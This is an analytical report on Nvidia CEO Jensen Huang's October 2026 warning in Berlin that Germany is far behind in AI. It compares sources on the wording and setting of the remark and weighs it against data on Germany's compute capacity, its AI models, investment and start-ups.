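# Jensen Huang's October 2026 warning that Germany is falling behind in AI

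## Nvidia, Germany and the Berlin summit

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, an American company that designs chips and software for artificial intelligence. In Berlin in October 2026 he said that it pained him to see Germany so far behind in technology, blamed a European habit of overthinking and told Germans to get going. He had come for the Invest in Germany Summit, a conference for investors that the German government held on 19 and 20 October, and for Nvidia's own conference, GTC Berlin, which ran from 20 to 22 October. Germany's economy was growing again after several weak years, though slowly. Chancellor Friedrich Merz was looking for foreign capital and technology, and Huang could offer some of both.

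### What Nvidia sells and who depends on it

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip on which developers train and run most AI models. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games, which requires many small, similar calculations that the chip can do at the same time. Training an AI model also requires many such calculations. The model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly, mostly by multiplying tables of numbers, until the outputs improve. An ordinary processor could do this too, but far too slowly to be useful.

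Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI models. The leading developers want so much of it that they plan in whole AI data centres, which are buildings full of AI chips with the power and cooling they need. Nvidia calls such a building an "AI factory". *NVIDIA and Deutsche Telekom Partner to Advance Germany’s Sovereign AI*, a post by Hacker on Nvidia's blog, quotes Huang's reasoning that a manufacturer needs one factory for making things and another "for creating the intelligence that powers them". Nvidia has expanded its product range to match. *英伟达GTC柏林大会即将开幕 黄仁勋将发表主题演讲* (2026), a Chinese preview of GTC Berlin from 凤凰网, describes a shift in emphasis from selling GPUs to selling AI factories. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, combines general processors, GPUs, networking and storage.

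The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI use Nvidia's chips and software, according to ABC News' *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026), an Associated Press report from Berlin. The software is a big reason customers stay. Nvidia has spent about two decades on CUDA, a set of programming tools for its GPUs, and researchers wrote much of the field's code with it. A developer who switches to another maker's chips has to adapt and retune that code. AMD sells competing GPUs, and Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so developers are not completely dependent on Nvidia.

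Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, four days after Huang's Berlin keynote, up 103% from a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, or about 93% of the total, and net income was $65.3 billion. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, was 74.8%. Few hardware makers keep that much, which suggests that buyers have no easy substitute.

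A government that wants AI data centres on its own soil will therefore probably need Nvidia's chips, and Huang has long encouraged governments to build such centres. ITPro's *Nvidia, Deutsche Telekom team up for "sovereign" industrial AI cloud* recalls that in 2024 he told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that a nation's AI "codifies your culture". In June 2025 he appeared in London, Paris and Berlin within about a week to announce AI infrastructure projects. Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced £1 billion for AI infrastructure in Britain, and President Emmanuel Macron spoke of a "fight for sovereignty" in France.

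Huang said in Paris on 13 October 2026, at the start of the tour that took him to Berlin, that Nvidia would announce about $2 billion of new AI investments or deals in Europe within a week. 凤凰网 reported that the company had already put about $8 billion into Europe over the previous year. When Huang tells a government that its country is slow, he is both a supplier it can hardly avoid and an investor it would like to keep. Nvidia also stands to gain if the government acts on his warning, because a country that hurries to build AI data centres will buy many GPUs.

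### Germany's economy in autumn 2026

Huang made his remark during an economic upswing. Projektgruppe Gemeinschaftsdiagnose, a group of leading research institutes, dated its start to the end of 2025 in *Aufschwung mit Strukturproblemen* (2026), the autumn forecast for the economics ministry. Output had grown at an increasing pace for three quarters and had passed its level from before the 2022 gas price crisis for the first time. The institutes expected growth of 1.3% in 2026, 0.7 percentage points more than they had forecast in the spring. Exports were also rising, according to taz's *Wirtschaft läuft besser als erwartet* (2026), though a lack of confidence remained a problem.

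On 8 October the government also forecast growth of 1.3% for 2026. The war in Iran had hurt Germany less than economists first expected, according to ntv's *Regierung rechnet mit 1,3 Prozent Wachstum für 2026* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Warum die deutsche Wirtschaft stärker wächst* (2026) lists Donald Trump's trade policy and tough competition from China among other pressures, and raises the question of whether the improvement will last.

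The institutes doubted that. They expected growth to slow to 1.1% in 2027 and 0.4% in 2028, and they called the upswing unusually weak by past standards. They attributed this mainly to demographics, which keep lowering Germany's potential growth, the pace an economy can sustain over time. The German state is also borrowing many billions to repair infrastructure and help companies adopt cleaner processes, and Walsroder Zeitung's *Kooperation mit Nvidia* (2026) describes this spending as a major driver of growth in 2026. The institutes expected the government deficit to widen from 4.1% of gross domestic product in 2026 to 4.7% in 2028. An economy can grow for some time on borrowed money without catching up in technology, so the better figures do not by themselves show that Huang is wrong.

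Merz remained under pressure to revive growth. In *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit*, Stanciuc (2026) attributes this pressure to strong foreign competition facing the carmakers, chemical companies and engineering firms on which German industry has long relied. Business groups kept demanding reforms after the government raised its economic forecast, according to *Reiche hebt Konjunkturprognose an* (Poelchau, 2026).

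Much of the German interest in Nvidia concerns these same industries. Physical AI is Nvidia's term for AI that controls robots, machines and vehicles. A physical AI model has to produce movements, such as those of a robot arm or a steering wheel, rather than text like a chatbot, so it needs data on how machines behave. German companies build such machines and collect such data. Much of the data is held by the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized companies, many of which are specialised manufacturers that supply larger firms or sell one kind of machine worldwide. At the summit Merz called the Mittelstand Germany's biggest advantage and, as Stanciuc reported, asked its firms to let AI use their data.

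### Merz and Huang since June 2025

Merz, a Christian Democrat, became chancellor in May 2025 and met Huang in Berlin the next month. His government needed good news about technology because Intel and Wolfspeed, two American chipmakers, had suspended plans for German factories in 2024. An Nvidia site in the country would be an early win for the new coalition, according to InnovationAus' *Nvidia to build first AI cloud for industrial applications in Germany*.

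heise online's *Germany wants to lead in AI* summarises the German government's account of the meeting. Merz stressed Germany's "claim to leadership" in AI. Huang promised hardware, software and expertise, and said that Nvidia would invest with German partners in computing infrastructure for the country's industry. The state would act as an anchor customer, pooling the computing needs of public bodies so that the new infrastructure had a buyer from the start.

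Merz said the cooperation could be a significant step towards digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its essential computing without depending on foreign suppliers. That is an odd description, because the chips would still come from Nvidia, an American company. It makes more sense if sovereignty means control over the building, its operation and the data inside, since Deutsche Telekom was to run the first project and committed to processing information by European standards.

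That first project was the Industrial AI Cloud, a data centre in Germany for industrial customers. Huang returned to Berlin later in 2025 to unveil it with Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, and Nvidia said then that it would go live in early 2026. By October 2026, Merz and Huang had worked together publicly and on friendly terms for well over a year. Huang made his criticism as a partner of the government, when the two sides were about to extend their partnership.

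### The summit and GTC Berlin

The federal government initiated the Invest in Germany Summit, the first gathering of its kind in the capital. Merz invited large companies, investment banks and funds to draw more private capital into the country. Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, argued that the investment Germany needs is too large for public money alone, so state spending can only spur private investment. The government also wanted to change how investors see the country, which made a rebuke from the most prominent guest awkward. *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026) quotes Merz as saying beforehand that the summit was partly about "the message investors are sending out to people in our country".

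The organisers expected around 200 business leaders. Siemens, Mercedes-Benz, Bayer, Lufthansa and Deutsche Telekom said they would send representatives, as did Boeing and Anthropic from the United States. The financial firms BlackRock and Goldman Sachs were also on the list. Merz brought about half his cabinet.

The events ran as follows:

- **Monday 19 October.** The summit opened in the evening with an invitation-only reception in a disused power station, under the motto "Red Carpet for Investments". Huang was the star guest and appeared on stage with Merz. Two German ministries signed a joint declaration of intent with Nvidia on physical AI, as ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026) reported that night.
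- **Tuesday 20 October.** The working day of the summit took place at ESMT, a private business school in the former State Council building of East Germany. The programme in German Federal Government's *Invest in Germany Summit Berlin 2026* (2026) paired ministers with executives. Economics minister Katherina Reiche and Siemens chief executive Roland Busch had the session on industrial AI and semiconductors. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger had the one on the digital economy and AI with Bastian Nominacher, a co-founder of the software company Celonis. GTC Berlin began the same day.
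- **Wednesday 21 October.** Huang gave the GTC keynote at the Tempodrom, a concert hall, before some 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists. ComputerBase's *Nvidia GTC Berlin 2026* (2026) had listed it for 11 in the morning.

Merz announced at the summit that companies had agreed to invest around €230 billion in Germany. The total includes projects that companies had announced earlier, according to *Companies agree to invest 230 billion euros in Germany* (2026), so not all of it resulted from the summit. Amazon plans to invest more than €16 billion in 2027 in areas including computing centres, AI, satellite internet and logistics. The asset manager Brookfield plans to invest several tens of billions over five years. Nvidia announced stakes in four German start-ups, including the robotics company Agile Robots.

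A larger figure that circulated alongside the summit came from Made for Germany, an initiative of around 150 companies and investors that Siemens and Deutsche Bank established. The initiative estimated that investment in AI, energy and defence in Germany could reach €4.1 trillion by 2035 under good conditions, but nobody has committed the money. According to Stanciuc, the members themselves intend to have invested more than €850 billion by 2028, after more than €200 billion in 2025.

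Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, three weeks after the Berlin keynote, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

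## What Huang said in Berlin

Huang's warning was in the German news hours before he took the stage with Merz on the evening of 19 October, so he must have said it earlier. Euronews' *Nvidia-Chef in Berlin* (2026) appeared at 11:48 that morning, and Rundschau Online's *Nvidia-Chef sieht Deutschland „weit abgehängt“* (2026) quoted him while the summit was still expecting its "star guest". Several later accounts merge the warning with the stage talk, which makes it look as though he rebuked the chancellor to his face.

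### The warning

No English transcript of the remark has turned up. The fullest version is a Chinese translation by 张, in *英伟达百亿美元投资落子德国*, an article on the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). In it, Huang says nothing pains him more than to see a country with first-rate technical skills so far behind in technology. He thinks the reason may be the European habit of overthinking everything. He feels that Germany has a huge amount of talent and should just get on with it.

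Huang's regret was emphatic. Rundschau Online's German version also begins "Nichts schmerzt mich mehr" ("nothing pains me more"), so the superlative is very probably his own. But he was much more tentative about the cause, suggesting only a possible one without an example. His advice fits his praise, since a country that already has the people mainly needs to start. Although he was scolding Germany, the advice would make little sense if he believed it could no longer catch up.

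Translations of Huang's remark differ on whether Germany is technologically strong now or used to be. It is strong now in 张's quotation and in *Nvidia-Chef in Berlin* (2026), a FinanzNachrichten report that calls it "ein hochtechnologisiertes Land", a highly technological country. *黄仁勋：德国如今在技术领域远远落后，让我感到痛心* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian broadcaster RT, describes a country that was once advanced, and 凤凰网科技's *黄仁勋劝英国创业者别想太多* (2026) describes one that ought to be at the forefront. 张's headline refers to a former technological power, but the quotation below it has no word for "former". The idea that Huang was mourning Germany's lost strength therefore rests on paraphrases and a headline. It also fits poorly with his next remarks, which described German talent as something the country still has.

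The quotation is also about technology in general and does not mention AI. Euronews and 凤凰网科技 both reported it as a judgment on Germany's place in the AI race. That reading is reasonable because Huang was touring Europe to promote AI, but none of these accounts gives the question he was answering.

### London or Berlin?

Sources also disagree about where Huang made the remark. RT reported that he made it in Berlin on 19 October, at the summit and other engagements. 华尔街见闻's *老黄吐槽德国* (2026), a short item with a video clip, gives the same date and places the remark at "an event in Berlin". But *黄仁勋惋惜* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha), reported that he said it in an interview in London.

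Huang had been in London a few days earlier. IT之家's *英伟达黄仁勋劝诫欧洲各国* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report, follows him through France, Sweden, Britain and Germany. In London he told journalists that Britain had clever people, a fine culture and an energetic young generation, yet always found a reason not to act. He thought the British were overthinking. According to 凤凰网科技, he added that his own company has a saying for this, "don't overthink". His remark about Germany also combines praise, reproach and encouragement, so it could easily come from the same round of interviews.

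*默茨：若和黄仁勋互换工作，我会穿上皮衣飞往柏林* (贺, 2026) combines Huang's warning with the stage talk and credits the BBC and 华尔街见闻, but does not indicate which material came from whom. The BBC may have interviewed Huang. He seems somewhat more likely to have given the warning in London than in Berlin. The timing rules out the summit itself, but not an earlier engagement in Berlin. Huang had made much the same complaint about Britain, so he was not singling Germany out.

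### "Far behind", *abgehängt* and "falling behind"

The German reports used the word *abgehängt*. The verb *abhängen* can mean to uncouple a railway wagon or to shake off a pursuer, and Germans also use the participle for regions and people left behind economically. Rundschau Online's "so weit abgehängt" keeps the distance in Huang's remark but also suggests that the others have pulled away for good. FinanzNachrichten wrote "so abgehängt wird", which means that the country is still in the process of being left behind.

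Other headlines went further than any version of the quotation. Gerke's *Völlig abgehängt*, an article for the German site Hardwareluxx, described Germany as "completely" left behind. FinanzNachrichten described Huang as "shocked by the conditions in Germany", which suggests he had just discovered a problem, whereas he had spoken of pain. In Chinese, 华尔街见闻 accused Germany of playing a good hand terribly, and in 贺's headline Europeans think too much and do too little. The headline added the part about doing too little, though it is a fair guess at what Huang meant.

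Euronews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns Germany is falling behind in AI race* (2026) gave English readers a milder version. It appeared at 23:12 on the same day and was by Patrick Drews, who had also written the German article. His German summary that morning described Germany as "stark zurückgefallen" (fallen a long way back). "Falling behind" leaves out the size of the gap, since a country that is falling behind may still be close to the leaders. The Chinese quotations and Rundschau Online's German both describe a large existing gap, so "far behind" is the safest English wording. Establishing how large the gap really is would require evidence beyond Huang's choice of words.

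### On stage with Merz

The conversation on the evening of 19 October was friendly from the start. The moderator asked Merz what he would do if he swapped jobs with Huang for a day. Merz said he would put on a leather jacket, fly to Berlin and tell the chancellor that he was ready to invest. Huang replied that this was what he was doing. 观察者网's *“世界科先声”编译：“没技术，谈啥监管？”* (2026) transcribes the exchange in Chinese, so most of Huang's lines from that evening are again available only in translation.

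Huang thanked German companies for much of Nvidia's history. He said the graphics card maker ELSA brought Nvidia from video games into professional workstations around 2000, and Audi brought it into cars in 2005. In 2020, he and Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz, agreed to develop self-driving cars together. He then described a future in which every company has a real factory and a digital copy of it, and most Germans work mainly in the copy.

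Huang backed Merz's appeal to the Mittelstand for data. He called Germany's data a natural resource that belongs to the country, and said it made no sense to export it and then buy back German intelligence that others had processed. *"I am giving you money!" Nvidia's CEO wants every country to build its own AI* (Basu, 2026) suggests, by its headline, that he makes a version of this argument to every government he visits.

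In his best-known line of the evening, Huang said that the expertise people have built up in their field belongs to them, and that AI can only augment their abilities, not replace them. He gave the example of someone with deep knowledge of a narrow branch of mechatronics, which combines mechanics and electronics. However clever a general AI became, he said, it would not automatically be the best expert in that branch.

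张 presents this as an answer to fears about jobs in German manufacturing. In the transcript, however, Huang was following on from Merz's appeal for data, and the "you" whose expertise he praised could mean German companies as much as their workers. A few minutes earlier, he had predicted that robots would do the production in automated factories. He gave an assurance about the value of knowledge but did not promise that people would keep their present jobs.

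The moderator then asked where Germany stood in the next phase of the global AI race. Without repeating or withdrawing his warning, Huang said that electrification had created three industrial centres, Germany, the United States and Japan. Over the past 50 years the United States had moved much of its heavy manufacturing to China, so the three were now Germany, Japan and China. He said China had industrialised while the computer industry was growing up, and was perhaps the only country equally comfortable with manufacturing and computer science. 观察者网 left out the word "perhaps" in its headline.

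That is a more polite way of telling Germany that it is weak in computing. It is also more precise than the original warning, because it doesn't criticize German manufacturing. Huang then argued that the weakness matters less than it used to. For decades the decisive skill was writing software, and the United States led in it. Now that people can tell a computer what they want and it writes the program, he said, the competition is starting again. He said electrons can never replace atoms, and Germany's strength is in atoms, meaning physical goods.

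He attached a condition to the compliment, saying that Germany must use the new technology and should not count on another chance. He immediately qualified this by saying that one should always assume another chance will not come, whether or not it does. In 贺's blunter version, Huang tells Merz that it may be too late for German manufacturing if it does not embrace AI now. Huang also said that Germany's workforce is ageing and skills disappear with each generation that retires, so people should teach what they know to AI and keep that knowledge in the country. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO urges German manufacturers to adopt AI* (2026) reported that he wanted makers of cars and machines to adopt AI quickly and "re-engineer" the economy.

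Another widely shared remark from the evening exists in two versions. Merz had asked Huang for advice on regulating AI. In 观察者网's transcript, Huang first says that safety is essential, then that there can be no talk of regulation without the corresponding technology. His next sentence makes clear that he means safety technology, which the industry has to invent, as Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz had to for self-driving cars. 观察者网's headline shortened this to a taunt, roughly "No technology, so what is there to regulate?" According to the outlet, many people who follow European AI felt that Huang had spoken for them.

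IT之家 reports that he said there will be nothing to regulate if the industry cannot flourish, which is closer to the taunt. He may have said both sentences, since his answer was long and he had announced three points. He also wanted regulators to focus on what people use AI for and leave the underlying technology alone. When Merz said it would be wrong to have either no rules or very strict ones, Huang told him to give Germany and the industry a chance. This was the closest he came on stage to the reproach about overthinking, and he was criticizing rules, not the European character.

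Hardwareluxx had headlined its report on the warning "Völlig abgehängt" ("completely left behind"). It titled Schilling's report on the conversation *Versöhnliche Worte und eine Warnung* ("conciliatory words and a warning"), which is a fair summary of the evening.

### The claims about investment and start-ups

According to EconoTimes' *Huang Puts Nvidia’s Germany Investment at Nearly $1 Billion* (2026), Huang also said at the summit on 20 October that Nvidia had invested nearly $1 billion in Germany over the previous year and was now a major venture investor there. He estimated that AI firms made up about half of the companies founded in Germany in the past two years.

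EconoTimes's date is doubtful, because 观察者网's transcript places the figure of nearly $1 billion in the evening conversation on 19 October. The transcript also has the same praise of German science and mathematics and the same advice to other investors to hurry, with Huang joking that otherwise he would take all the good deals and make the money himself. Either he repeated himself the next day or EconoTimes misdated the conversation.

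The estimate about new companies cannot be literally true, because Germans register hundreds of thousands of businesses a year, most of them shops, trades and one-person services. Huang presumably meant technology start-ups, where half is at least conceivable, but EconoTimes gives no source for the number. A few days after reproaching Europeans for thinking too much, he used the estimate to describe Germans who had already started and to tell other investors that they were the slow ones.

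### The GTC keynote

By Wednesday 21 October, Huang was talking mostly about Europe as a whole. "Europe's AI economy is starting, and it's accelerating, and it's great to see," he told the audience at the Tempodrom, ABC News reported. According to *Technologiekonferenz GTC*, a report from the German news agency dpa published by Ostfriesen-Zeitung, he rejected fears that Europe would no longer play a role in AI and called it a central player in the new AI economy. He said there was no doubt that every company in Europe would become an AI company. He added that Nvidia had been rooted in Europe for 33 years, which is as long as Nvidia has existed.

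During the speech, protesters stood up and demanded on a banner that Huang "clean up" his business. He promised to talk to them later and asked security staff not to handle them roughly.

Huang's tone was upbeat, but he still pressed for action. ABC News began its report with him urging Europe's AI industry to get going, though it was the reporter, not Huang, who called the industry "lagging." ntv's *Nvidia-Chef fordert von deutscher Wirtschaft Fokus auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported the same afternoon that he had called on German business to concentrate fully on using AI.

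Huang softened the warning in his later remarks but did not withdraw it. In the reported remarks, he never said that Germany had caught up or that he had been wrong to call it far behind. An AI economy that is only "starting" in late 2026 is behind the American one almost by definition, and his hopes for Europe were about the role it could still play. He dropped the expression of pain and the general complaint about overthinking, and praised more at length, but he kept the call to hurry. He had given the warning to a journalist or at some smaller event. On Monday evening he was the guest of a chancellor who was courting investors, and on Wednesday he was speaking to developers and partners who buy or build on Nvidia's products. The change of audience probably explains the change of tone better than a change of mind within three days.

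## How far behind Germany is

Huang did not say in which respect Germany is far behind, and the gap varies a lot by measure. Germany has very little of the world's compute and develops hardly any of the leading AI models. Its AI companies attract a tiny fraction of the money that American ones do. But German businesses use AI more than the European average, and German research is respectable.

### Germany's share of compute

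Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% in the United States, ABC News reported from GTC Berlin. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, the president of General Catalyst, a firm that invests in AI companies, called compute "the big bottleneck" before Huang's speech.

The American figure is probably older than it looks, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) has the same 75%, with 15% for China, and describes the roles of Germany, Britain and Japan as marginal. It adds up the performance of large clusters of AI chips. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*, estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, though they believe the distribution is broadly representative. The data are good enough to show that the United States is far ahead, but less reliable for a small share such as Europe's, which a few missing clusters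 could change noticeably.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, has since reached a similar result with a different method, using customs records to work out where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Europe shares the remaining 18% or so with Japan, India, the Gulf states and everyone else, so 5% for Europe is plausible and might be a little low.

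Another estimate is much gloomier. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that 87% of AI compute is in the United States and 11% in China. That would leave about 2% for the rest of the world, including Europe. The estimates may differ partly because of how they treat ownership, since an American company's data centre in Frankfurt could be counted as German or American. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute.

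Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer put the share for Germany alone at less than 2% in a paper on the German digital ministry's website. They also think Germany is expanding its capacity less ambitiously than other countries, including France and Britain.

Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, measures data centre capacity by the electrical power available to the computers. In a presentation on the German market, Bitkom (2025) put capacity for AI and high-performance computing at 530 megawatts in 2025 and forecast 2,020 megawatts for 2030. Germany's data centres of all kinds had 2,980 megawatts in 2025. The United States had about 48,000 megawatts in 2024, 16 times as much, and its ten largest data centres together matched the capacity of all of the roughly 2,000 in Germany, according to Bitkom's comments on the government's data centre strategy.

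Germany's data centre capacity is growing quickly, but it is forecast to fall further behind that of the United States. Bitkom's *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026) reported record investment of €23.5 billion in German data centres in 2026, up 57% on the year before. Its headline also referred to the growing lead of the United States and China. Bitkom's forecasts, which Wagner (2026) presented in June, show capacity rising by 2030 from 3 to 5 gigawatts in Germany, from 38 to 64 in China and from 48 to 95 in the United States. American capacity would then be 19 times Germany's, up from 16 times.

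Germany compares better with its neighbours. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, includes an index of cloud computing capacity in which the United States has 100 points, China 35, Britain 18, Germany 16 and France 7. The index covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI, so it overstates the AI capacity of countries with many older data centres. But France has much bigger plans. A 2025 list of chip clusters by Epoch AI includes a planned French campus with about 500,000 AI chips and 1,000 megawatts of power, nearly twice what Germany had in total for AI and high-performance computing. Developers don't complete every project they announce, but if this one opens around 2028 as planned, France will probably overtake Germany.

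Counts of data centres are a poor substitute for any of these figures because a small server building counts the same as a giant AI site. The United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Euronews (2026). MUFG puts the United States at roughly 45% of the world's data centres but 75% of their computational power.

### The gap after allowing for the size of the economy

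A large economy can be expected to have more compute than a small one. Dividing each region's share of world compute by its share of world output corrects for this. A result of 1 means a region has as much compute as expected for the size of its economy.

| Region | Share of AI compute | Share of world output | Compute share divided by output share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% (ABC News) | about 26% | 2.9 |
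| China | 15% (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | about 17% | 0.9 |
| Europe | 5% (ABC News) | about 25% (Europe 2031) | 0.2 |
| Germany | less than 2% (Fox and colleagues) | about 4.3% | less than 0.5 |

The output shares for the three countries are approximate and use market exchange rates.

Adjusting for economic output barely narrows the gap between Europe and the United States, because their economies are about the same size. The United States has 15 times as much compute as Europe before the adjustment and about 14 times as much after it. The adjustment matters more for Germany: the United States has at least 37 times as much raw compute, but at least 6 times as much relative to output.

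The figure for Germany may well be worse than 6 to 1, because "less than 2%" is only an upper limit on its share of the world's AI compute. A 2% share would give Germany 40% of Europe's AI compute, although it produces only about a sixth of Europe's output. If it had a sixth of Europe's compute, its world share would be below 1% and the American lead relative to output would be about 14 to 1, as for Europe as a whole.

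The United States has 16 times Germany's capacity in data centres of every kind and an economy about six times as large, so its lead after the same correction is less than 3 to 1. Germany is therefore further behind in AI compute than in computing generally.

German companies can still use chips located in other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, since many are available over the internet. A carmaker in Stuttgart, for example, can rent GPUs in Virginia. But Fox and colleagues argue that a country without its own AI compute becomes more dependent on others and risks falling behind economically. The importance of Germany's low share depends on how safe it is to rent from American companies, which is the question behind digital sovereignty. Still, "far behind" accurately describes the amount of compute in Germany.

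### The Industrial AI Cloud

The best-known German attempt to narrow the gap is the Industrial AI Cloud. When Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom announced it in June 2025, Hacker wrote that the first phase would have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and called it Germany's largest single AI deployment. That can only be true of commercial deployments, because JUPITER, a research supercomputer in Jülich, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, according to Nvidia.

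As Cyprus Mail reported, Huang promised in Paris the same week to increase Europe's AI computing capacity tenfold within two years, which means by mid-2027.

Telekom opened the data centre in Munich's Tucherpark in February 2026, on schedule and about eight months after the announcement. The first stage cost around €1 billion, according to Bernhard's article *Ausverkauft* in the Swiss trade magazine Computerworld. Customers include Siemens, Daimler Truck, the chemical park operator Currenta and the robotics companies Agile Robots and Wandelbots. Developers are also training Soofi, a German language model, there. Telekom says the centre has cut Daimler Truck's tests of new vehicle functions from seven days to less than one.

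Accounts differ on how quickly Telekom's AI computing centre in Munich filled up. *Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* (2026), a FinanzNachrichten report from September, put its use at just over 60% of capacity after seven months. Two months later, Ferri Abolhassan, the Telekom board member who runs its IT subsidiary T-Systems, said it was sold out. *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München*, a dpa report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, described it as full shortly after launch, which does not fit the September figure. Telekom may have sold the rest in the autumn, or "sold out" may refer to signed contracts and 60% to chips in use. Either way, demand was strong enough for Telekom to expand.

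On 9 November 2026 Telekom announced that it would spend almost €250 million more on the site, double its number of chips and raise its power to 20 megawatts. It did not give the number of chips or a delivery date. If the first stage has the 10,000 GPUs that Nvidia announced, the expanded site will have about 20,000. Germany's flagship for industry would then have about 2% of the million GPUs that the American developer OpenAI expected to have by the end of 2025, according to Bitkom.

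Abolhassan told reporters that he could easily fill six or seven more floors. He said that money, land and even electricity were available, but that everyone who offered them asked whether Telekom could find enough customers to earn the money back. Bernhard reported that the Blackwell chips sell well but the other type of card in the building is harder to sell. The Munich site is a success, completed on time and with paying customers, but it is too small to change Germany's share of world compute noticeably.

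### The EU's AI gigafactories

An AI gigafactory, one of the very large AI computing centres the European Union plans to support, would be several times larger. In March 2025 the European Commission planned to put $20 billion into four of them. By November 2026 the plan was for seven at about €30 billion, as Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin. Hacker said the programme would have 100,000 GPUs and was due to go online in 2027, with Germany among its backers.

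Germany's part in it was still uncertain in November 2026. Telekom was interested, and its chief executive, Höttges, preferred to build in Bavaria, but the company had not decided to invest. Höttges was disappointed by the EU's bidding terms. According to Bernhard, he said that the original plan provided for 30 to 35% of the capacity to be in use. This covered only the computing part of the project, so he expected to reach at most 10 to 15% overall. Operators would also have to reserve 60% of capacity for the public sector and bear the cost when it stood idle. He said his investors could not finance that at present.

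Höttges has an interest in complaining, because better terms would make Telekom money. But interface, a Berlin think tank, raised a similar concern from the outside. In a policy brief on the gigafactories, it argues that the EU has treated a shortage of compute as the main obstacle and neglected demand. It says the centres can fulfil their purpose of training and running leading AI models only if planners ensure from the start that enough customers will use them.

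A data centre is unlikely to open in 2027 unless someone has committed by the end of 2026 to building it. Europe 2031 forecasts that most of any large addition to European capacity would start operating in 2030 or 2031, even if governments decided on it in 2026. Some private companies are not waiting for the EU. The digital division of the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is building a large data centre in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin. It should open at the end of 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Boom lässt Strombedarf von Rechenzentren stark steigen* (2026).

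### Leading AI models

Germany is even further behind in developing leading AI models. Stanford University's annual AI Index counts how many notable models, meaning those with a large impact on the field, each country's developers release. American organisations produced 50 in 2025 and Chinese ones 30, twice as many as the year before, according to The Next Web (2026). *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, by Data Party THU, lists 31 for China, five for South Korea and one each for Canada, France and Britain, but does not include Germany.

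Most of the models come from a few companies. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven, so a country's score depends largely on whether one of these firms is headquartered there. Britain has a score of one, although Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London. The index evidently counts Google's models as American.

The difference between Germany's zero and one for France or Britain means little by itself, but France has an advantage that the count doesn't show. The Paris company Mistral develops general-purpose language models and sells them internationally, and no German company does this on a similar scale. Germany's best-known developers are more specialised. According to NVIDIA in 2025, DeepL in Cologne makes translation software with more than 10 million monthly users, and Black Forest Labs in Freiburg makes the FLUX image generators. Neither competes with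 OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most capable general models.

China shows that a country can catch up. Its best models were less than three percentage points behind the American ones in the index's comparison, The Next Web reported. Germany has no general model that close to the American ones, so "far behind" is fair here too. It would be just as fair for Britain and almost as fair for France.

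### Private investment and the number of start-ups

Investors put $285.9 billion into private AI companies in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to AI Index figures reported by The Next Web. California companies received $218 billion of the US total.

According to the previous edition of the AI Index, German AI companies received about $2 billion in investment in 2024, compared with $2.6 billion for France, $4.5 billion for Britain and $109 billion for the United States. American companies received around 55 times as much as German ones, or about nine times as much relative to the size of the economy. The American total then grew by a factor of 2.6 in 2025. German companies would have needed more than $5 billion that year to keep the ratio the same.

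These private investment totals are only a rough guide to how far behind Germany is. American investors spent 23 times as much as Chinese investors in 2025, yet the two countries' best models were close. The totals leave out state money and the research that large companies fund from their own profits, which is a big omission for Germany, with its many established manufacturers.

German state spending would not close the gap either. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024 totaled $505 million in Germany, $320 million in France and $1.6 billion in Britain. Germany committed 40% of its total in 2024, so spending was accelerating, but from a low level. In both private and public funding, Germany is in the same range as France, clearly behind Britain and far behind the United States.

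Huang estimated that about half of Germany's newest companies are AI firms, which would suggest that the country is catching up quickly. His estimate is probably too high, even for technology start-ups alone. The German Startup Association counted about 2,800 new start-ups in 2024. If half were AI firms, Germany would gain about 2,800 AI companies in two years at that rate. The appliedAI initiative's list of German AI start-ups had just under 700 companies in 2024 and more than 900 in 2025, including those founded many years earlier. Nvidia's own start-up programme, Inception, had about 900 members in Germany in March 2025, as Hacker mentioned.

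Huang could defend the number with a looser definition. Almost every software company founded in 2026 uses AI, so if every start-up with an AI feature counts as an AI firm, half is quite possible. The appliedAI list excludes companies that only have an AI feature. Under that stricter definition, the share is more likely to be around a tenth, since the list grew by about 250 companies in a year when Germans founded several thousand start-ups.

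### Use of AI by businesses

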